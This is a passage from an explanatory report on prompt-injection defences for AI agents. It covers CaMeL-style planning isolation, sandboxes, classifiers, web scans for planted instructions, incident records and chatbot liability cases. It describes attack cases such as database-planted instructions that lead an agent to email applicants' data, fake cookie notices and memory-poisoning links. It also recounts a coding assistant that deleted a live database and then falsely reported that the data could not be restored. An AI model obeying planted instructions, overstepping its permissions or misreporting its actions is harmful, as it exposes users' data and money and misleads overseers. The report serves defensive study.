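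On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Nearly all of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but these were fixed attacks, and contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had hijacked every model they tried. For a model like GPT-5.5, CaMeL's benefit is that it also restricts attacks nobody has tried yet, and a test on known attacks can't measure that.

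Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to finish its program before any of the data had been read. CaMeL's program can't add a step that turns out to be needed halfway through, as an ordinary agent can. In some runs, an agent could not find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates, and the program continued with the wrong data. Isolating the planning model can therefore make an application less reliable for honest users.

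Policies have greater drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with its policies off and then on. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar comparison for another design that plans before it reads. The table shows the effect of adding policies when planning was already separate. For CaMeL, it includes only attacked runs that finished.

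| System | Honest tasks completed, no policies | Honest tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, no policies | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |
| *SPA* | 53% | 29% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |

Policies stopped the last few successful attacks but nearly halved the number of legitimate tasks completed. AgentDojo probably understates the value of policies, though. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a legitimate plan would never include, so separate planning was generally enough to stop the attack. Policies matter more when an attacker plants a false address or amount for a step already in the plan.

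Attacks succeeded against both designs on one banking task, which asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In two of the successful attacks on CaMeL, the planning model had written a loop to carry out whatever instructions the file contained, which again let the file's author choose the agent's actions. All four successful attacks on SPA came from the same task.

### Later designs

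Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that recovers most of the lost work. Its planning model can *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which means approving it in advance for a sensitive step. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the plan can endorse the payment details in that file. The model makes this decision before any untrusted text can influence it. Randori also tests each plan on a simulated account until it runs without errors.

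With its policies always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with policies. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Without endorsement, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

Garby and colleagues also found faults in CaMeL's tracking. For example, if a program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the interpreter then treated the value as trusted. This was a mistake in ordinary code, like the bug in Meta's account recovery. Randori's interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot influence public output, except by affecting whether a program finishes. The guarantee holds only if the developer labels the data sources correctly.

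Protecting every agent separately is not enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them, and pasted the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The summary still contained an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

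Multi-CaMeL gives each agent its instructions and its data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. This is similar to the parameterised queries that protect databases. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts against each of the five models. Performance on the industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

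CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs. A company might forbid an agent to disconnect a computer from the network without the security team's approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after hours of other work. CaMeLoT checks every path the program could take. If one breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model to repair.

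Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plans for such agents averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, but that figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. Single attempts at the same 109 tasks succeeded 28 percent of the time. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

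Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit a plan without adding anything to it. Most browsing plans include a step that closes cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. The researchers had other models check the screen, but these checks stopped the attacks only when they also obstructed a lot of legitimate browsing.

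How much rules reduce an agent's usefulness may depend heavily on how well they fit its work. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that rules on data flow raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 percent while lowering attack success. For Kimi K2.5, which was already completing nearly every task, the same rules blocked some safe actions. Companies have begun to offer such tools to developers. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its framework for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private.

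### What simpler limits stop

Simpler limits than CaMeL are enough for many applications. A shop's assistant that can only look up orders and pay refunds may need only a cap on refunds and an identity check. Each simple limit stops only one kind of manipulation, so operators usually have to combine several.

| Limit | Manipulation it stops | Manipulation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | One large theft, whatever the story | Many small thefts, and false claims below the cap |
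| Identity check in code | A stranger who claims to own an account | An account's real owner who lies, or a thief who has the owner's login |
| Allowed destinations | Sending data directly to an unknown site or address | Sending it through an approved site that forwards visitors or lets anyone publish |
| Sandbox | Damage to files and accounts outside the sandbox | Damage inside it, and false results |
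| Safe Url | Hiding private data in a web address that the agent opens | False or misleading content on the page |

An identity check is the clearest example of a rule that belongs in code. In Nakash and colleagues' simulated shop, a customer with a prepared lie occasionally got GPT-4o to break its written rule that customers must be verified. If the refund tool won't run until the customer has logged in, no story can get around that requirement. But the check can't establish whether a logged-in customer's parcel really failed to arrive.

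A rule can also restrict which tools an agent calls and what values it passes to them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared two systems of this kind, Progent and its own APC, on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded against either. Under attack, the agents completed just under 60 percent of banking tasks and 87 to 89 percent of office tasks. People had to write Progent's rules by hand, which is easier for a bank's payment tool than for an assistant that takes open-ended requests.

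Sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of a computer, have a similar drawback. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls them safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT runs the small applications it builds for users in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for consent.

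Safe Url, OpenAI's check on data leaving a conversation, deals with a leak that users rarely notice, since a web address can carry information about them. In a harmless example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT uses the fact that a user lives in London to offer a link to a car-search page with "London" in the address. Opening the link reveals to the site where the user lives. An attacker who has manipulated the model could collect more private information in the same way.

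OpenAI considered letting agents open only well-known sites, as it explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). But many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an approved address can lead to an attacker's site. A short list would also produce frequent warnings that users would learn to ignore.

Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address was already public. OpenAI keeps an index of web addresses that its crawler found without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and the agent opens it. Otherwise the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and it causes little disruption when an agent is reading published articles. It is more disruptive on sites that opt out of the index, where ChatGPT asks the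 user to confirm every link.

### Whether people read what they approve

Many of these limits ultimately rely on asking the user for permission. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve requests carelessly, since most requests are harmless.

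Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with auto mode.

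*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61 percent. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 percent versus 43 percent). Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make developers review actions closely, though the survey can't show why.

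Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports about coding agents and users' files studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

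*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even an attentive person can miss a danger that is not in the action itself. An email to a supplier may look harmless to a user who doesn't know that the agent earlier copied the email's figures from a confidential file. CaMeL's labels would keep track of where the figures came from.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes and 3 percent of individual requests, although they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to let through several kinds of sensitive action. This suggests that applications should ask for approval less often and show more each time. A design like CaMeL makes that easier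 because the whole program is written before any of it runs, so, as Foerster and colleagues note, a user could approve it once.

### Classifiers on incoming content and outgoing actions

Companies increasingly use classifiers, usually other models, to make these decisions automatically. Anthropic's auto mode does this in two layers. The incoming layer adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction before the agent reads it, and the outgoing layer can block a potentially harmful action.

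The outgoing classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a mistaken or manipulated agent could use them to justify its action, and withholds tool results because an attacker may have written them. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number found by a search from one the agent made up.

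A fast check examines every action that reaches this layer, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the fast check flags. Anthropic measured the effect of adding the slower check:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (of 52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (of 1,000 invented ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

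The slower check almost eliminated false alarms but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. With only 52 real cases, the true share could be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of these cases, an agent had gone further than its user wanted, with no attacker involved. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent gets an explanation and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user.

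By these figures the classifier is far from reliable, but it did much better than the testers in Anthropic's study. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so asking people to review everything the classifier allowed would have added very little, at least if they were as inattentive as these testers.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test for the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among attacks Anthropic had never received, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

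The evaluation in which none of 720 attacks succeeded is weak evidence for auto mode, because the classifiers had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time without any safeguards. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since 19 percent of attempts succeeded without its own automatic reviewer and 5.8 percent succeeded with it. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who tries repeatedly still has a good chance of succeeding.

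In its office software, Google also combines classifiers with fixed rules, including rules on which tools an agent may use one after another. Gavish explains that staff can change a rule at once when a new attack appears, but retraining a classifier takes longer. Google runs simulated attacks with and without each defence, but Gavish gives no results.

### Where limits depend on good judgement

A spending cap doesn't block a refund for a false claim if the amount is below the cap. Checks on the login and the tool don't block it either, because the customer is logged in and the tool is the right one. CaMeL's labels wouldn't help, because true and false claims both come from customers and are equally untrusted. A policy that blocked every refund based on a customer's word would end refunds for damaged goods. Code can sometimes check a claim against a courier's records, but if a customer writes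 that a jumper came with a hole in it, somebody has to judge whether to believe it.

Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false request for payment. The agent followed the user's instruction using data that the plan had endorsed. Without endorsement, it would have refused real requests as well as the false one. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation included the same failure, which its developers considered outside the set of attacks CaMeL was meant to prevent.

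Anthropic's classifier also relies on judgement. For most of the dangerous actions it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of proposed code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A list of permitted commands can't settle that, because whether a command is acceptable depends on whether the user wants it.

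Limits also depend on a competent planning model. Foerster and colleagues found that the choice of planning model affected performance more than the choice of model that operated the screen. The weaker planners left out what to do when something unexpected appeared. Strict limits should therefore reduce performance less as models improve, as they did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

Reliability and limits can partly substitute for each other. If an assistant wrongly grants 1 percent of dishonest requests, a $50 cap keeps the average loss to at most 50 cents per dishonest request. If it wrongly grants 0.1 percent, the shop could raise the cap to $500 with the same maximum average loss, and far fewer honest customers would have to wait for staff. But if attackers then found a story that always worked, each dishonest request could cost the shop $500 instead of $50.

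## How much manipulation there is and who pays for it

Whether a shop can afford to raise its refund cap depends on how many people try to cheat it and who bears the loss. An operator has less reason to prevent a loss that falls on its customers.

Published figures on attacks are mostly counts of attempts. An instruction planted on a web page is an attempt even if no agent reads it. It succeeds if an agent obeys it, and it causes a loss only if the agent's action harms someone.

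### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of the public web for indirect prompt injections. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages from the English-speaking web every month. A simple search for typical attack wording mostly turned up research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore filtered the pages with software that looked for common phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and had people review what was left.

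Many of the remaining instructions were harmless. Pranksters had hidden text that would make an AI assistant change its tone, and some site owners wanted assistants to add useful context to their summaries. Other owners wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors, or tried to keep AI systems away. One tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted every file on the user's computer if an agent had followed them.

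Google judged the malicious instructions unsophisticated. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But when it repeated the search on several versions of the archive, it found 32 percent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen instructions or a few thousand.

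In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases that suggest a planted instruction. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The table covers all 15,387, and some instructions appear in more than one row because they had several purposes.

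| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators placed 81 percent of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites, so most of the conflict is between site owners and the companies that scrape their pages. Fewer than 2 percent were in comments and other user posts, where an outsider would attack through someone else's site. The 13 attempts to steal data mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to customer records.

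Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often models obey these instructions. They chose 100 of the instructions, gave the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models obeyed most often, in 8 percent of plain-text trials. Closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6 percent of trials across all formats. Overall, models obeyed most often when the page was in plain text, in 3.9 percent of trials, probably because plain text leaves out the page's code, which can show that the instruction was hidden from human readers.

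At a 3.9 percent success rate, an agent that read archived pages at random would follow a planted instruction about once in three million pages. But real agents don't choose pages at random. The researchers also tested only summaries, and an agent with tools and safeguards might behave differently. A scan of the public web also misses the most direct attack, which is to email the person whose agent the attacker wants to hijack. It misses pages behind a login too, and sites that show the instruction to AI agents but a clean page to the archive's crawler.

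Planted instructions tend to last. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an instruction then. This doesn't show whether the number of planted instructions is growing, because the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025 and so missed instructions that owners had removed by then.

The security company Forcepoint also looked for such instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint thought identical templates on different sites were a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found the same repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of all instructions. Since most of the instructions were on the site operators' own pages, operators copying from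 one another could explain the repetition equally well.

### Attacks that security products detect

Security companies can see some of the traffic that a web archive misses. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of all prompts the company observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point called the rise "consistent with" indirect prompt injection becoming a practical threat, because attacks inside a document or web page arrive with a lot of other text, whereas attacks typed into a chat are usually short.

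That cautious wording is appropriate. Check Point also observed that prompts were getting longer as more companies used agents that read web pages and documents. More long prompts mean more detections in long prompts, even if the share that contains an attack stays the same. False alarms could also account for part of the figure. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 harmless prompt in 100 would report a rate of 1 percent even if there were no attacks, and the fast check in Anthropic's auto mode raised false alarms more often than that. A detection also doesn't show whether the attack would have worked, and the count leaves out attacks that the product missed.

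Check Point Research also describes a Microsoft finding that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, in 50 cases altogether. Clicking a link produced a summary, but also saved a note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. These were legitimate businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them more favorably. The user may buy a worse product months later as a result, and has almost no way of discovering why the assistant suggested it.

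### Incidents on record

In June 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reviewed incidents involving AI agents. The review cites disclosed software flaws, suppliers' warnings or breach reports for nearly every type of risk, whereas the 2025 edition described plausible threats, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

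The headline goes further than the article's evidence. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, but a technique can appear in six categories and still cause only a small share of incidents. One of the article's main examples involved no injection into a model. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a software package on which many agent frameworks depend, was available for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads, though a download does not necessarily mean that anything was stolen.

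OWASP also discusses the Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database with no attacker involved. The assistant then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. OWASP notes that an attacker could have used the same permissions to do the same damage, and concludes that companies should not leave safety and security to separate teams. This supports limiting what an agent can do, whether attacks or accidents turn out to be more common.

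In August, OWASP released a new edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications, and for the first time it compared the votes of security practitioners with a record of incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

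Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. Misinformation, which means wrong output that looks credible, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Taken at face value, the record suggests that ordinary errors cause more trouble than manipulation.

OWASP argues that the count understates the danger of injection because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if operators had not disclosed successful attacks. The explanation also depends on the defences working, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of those they tested. However, they used far more effort than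 an ordinary criminal would, so the defences may still stop most of the attacks that operators face.

The source of the incidents is a more serious problem for both sides. Vulnerability databases record reported software flaws. A customer who talks a shop's AI assistant into a refund will not report it, and the shop may never notice. The databases can also include flaws that a researcher demonstrated but that caused no loss. They therefore can't be used to estimate how much money errors or attacks have cost.

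Google's figures end in February 2026 and Check Point's in May. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has published a roundup of incidents and disclosed attacks from July through September, but it covers selected major cases, so it can't show whether attacks continued to increase.

Laws that require companies to report incidents may eventually produce better figures. Help Net Security mentions two EU laws. DORA gives financial firms four hours to notify regulators of major incidents, and NIS2, a cybersecurity law for important services, requires an early warning within 24 hours. But even many small improper refunds would be unlikely to count as major incidents.

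### A wrong answer that nobody provoked

Courts have begun to decide who pays when an application misleads an honest customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to the funeral. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this advice. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket, and Air Canada refused the refund.

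British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It treated the wrong answer as *negligent misrepresentation*. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the five things the tribunal found:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its chatbot made a statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada was negligent in making that statement.
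- Moffatt relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Re*). It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another, so the link to the correct policy did not help the airline.

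The damages were $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The case is more famous than that sum or its legal weight would suggest, since other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the law lecturer Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on the automated tools that companies program in advance. The chatbot may have been such a tool, because Moffatt used it in the month when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it applies at least as well to a language model.

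### Whether the ruling protects a customer who tricked the bot

A customer who tricks a chatbot would probably fail to prove reliance. Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and spent money because of it. If a customer invents a refund policy and gets the chatbot to confirm it, the customer knows the policy is false and hasn't lost anything by believing it. The same is true of the man who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to offer him a car for a dollar.

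He might instead have argued that the chatbot formed a contract by accepting his offer. Courts in common-law countries generally don't enforce a bargain against a seller who made an obvious mistake if the buyer knew about it. A price of one dollar for a new car makes that knowledge easy to prove. A discount code, like the ones Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into issuing, would be much harder to dismiss as a mistake, because real shops offer discounts every day.

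The hardest cases lie between honesty and trickery. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant five times whether a worn jacket qualifies for a refund, and is told no four times and then yes. The customer hasn't lied, but has good reason to doubt the fifth answer. A tribunal that knew about the earlier answers might find it unreasonable to rely on the last one. The customer could submit a screenshot of the fifth answer alone, so the shop would need its own record of the whole conversation. Nadella recommends such records for investigating failures, and they would be just as useful for defending against a claim.

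An honest customer misled by an assistant is in much the same position whether the assistant erred by itself or a third party manipulated it. An attacker might plant a false refund policy on a page the assistant reads, and the assistant might repeat it to a customer who believes it and loses money. That customer has relied on the operator's website just as Moffatt did. The operator could argue that it took reasonable care and that a criminal defeated its precautions, but that argument would be weak if the operator had done nothing about a well-known kind of attack.

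### Later rulings in Germany

Two German courts extended this responsibility in 2026, in cases where no customer was claiming a refund. One case concerned Aesthetify, a company whose managing directors are two doctors who perform beauty treatments. A consumer organisation sued under the law against misleading advertising, alleging that the chatbot on the company's website had falsely described the doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the two doctors responsible for the chatbot's statements.

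Rare errors matter more with a claim of this kind. Moffatt came across one wrong answer by chance, but an organisation looking for grounds to sue can keep asking until it gets one, as an attacker would. If a chatbot misstates a doctor's qualifications in 1 percent of conversations, and the conversations are independent, someone who asks 300 times has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one false statement. The person asking doesn't need to trick the chatbot or to have lost any money.

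In the other case, a regional court in Munich granted a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The court also held that free speech protection does not cover such statements, because an algorithm produces them. Security Management reports that Google will appeal and that the ruling is not final. Google responded that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate, but a low average error rate does little for a person or company about whom a summary is false.

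The injunction requires Google to stop a particular claim from appearing, which a language model can't guarantee. A model that has learned to avoid a statement may still produce it occasionally, in different words or in answer to a different question. A company under such an injunction would probably need ordinary software that blocks all summaries on the subject. So a limit outside the model can be useful even when the harm consists only of words.

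*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) discusses the Air Canada and Google cases together and argues that liability is one of the public's most important means of demanding accuracy. That seems right for errors that people notice. The shopper who ordered from a fake store after asking ChatGPT knew something had gone wrong, but a user who doesn't know that their assistant has learned to favour one company would not think to sue.

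### What a chatbot without tools can cost

These rulings show that a chatbot can cost its operator money even if it has no tools. Suppose 10,000 honest customers a year ask a company's chatbot about refunds, and it misinforms 1 percent of them. If each of those 100 customers lost as much as Moffatt and recovered it, the company would pay $65,088. If only one in ten made a claim, the company would pay about $6,500. Capping the payments a chatbot can issue would not reduce either sum, because a tribunal sets the amount and the company pays it without going through the chatbot.

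Making the chatbot more reliable works well against this kind of loss. Honest customers don't search for its weak points, so if the company reduces wrong answers from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, it can expect about a tenth as many claims. The same improvement might barely slow down an attacker who knows which question still produces an error. For answers where mistakes cost the most, the company can also bypass the model and have ordinary software display the exact text of the refund policy whenever a customer asks about it. This would also stop a dishonest customer from talking the chatbot into a different policy.

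Insurance may not cover such claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability policies. The exclusion was written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for much of the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. Both exclusions are optional, so whether they apply depends on the operator's policy.

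In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London saw a market in the same risk and began to offer a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that covers claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model beforehand and measures later performance against that assessment. This works better for a chatbot whose accuracy declines after an update than for manipulation, because an attacker can exploit a weakness the model has had from the beginning while its accuracy with honest customers stays the same.

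### One legal duty for errors and attacks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers ordinary errors and attacks under a single duty. It requires every high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

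The robustness part of the duty requires the system to cope as well as possible with mistakes and malfunctions, including those that arise when it deals with people or other systems. The cybersecurity part requires it to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does or produces. The article mentions several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, but doesn't name prompt injection. A provider can't satisfy the article with a high accuracy score alone, or with strong defences around a system that is often wrong.

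The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers a stranger who plants an instruction on a web page. It is a weaker fit for a customer with a valid account, who has permission to use the system but not to get a refund by lying to it. A provider could argue that the cybersecurity part does not apply to that customer. Avižienis and colleagues avoided this difficulty by counting anyone who tries to exceed their own authority as an intruder.

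Most of the applications in the public cases would fall outside Article 15 anyway, because the Act reserves the high-risk category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A shop's refund assistant would not normally be high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants would. Article 15 therefore obliges providers of such ranking systems to prepare for attacks like David C's example of a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV. This kind of attack is already happening on a small scale. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 planted instructions that promoted job candidates, on 23 websites.

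The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
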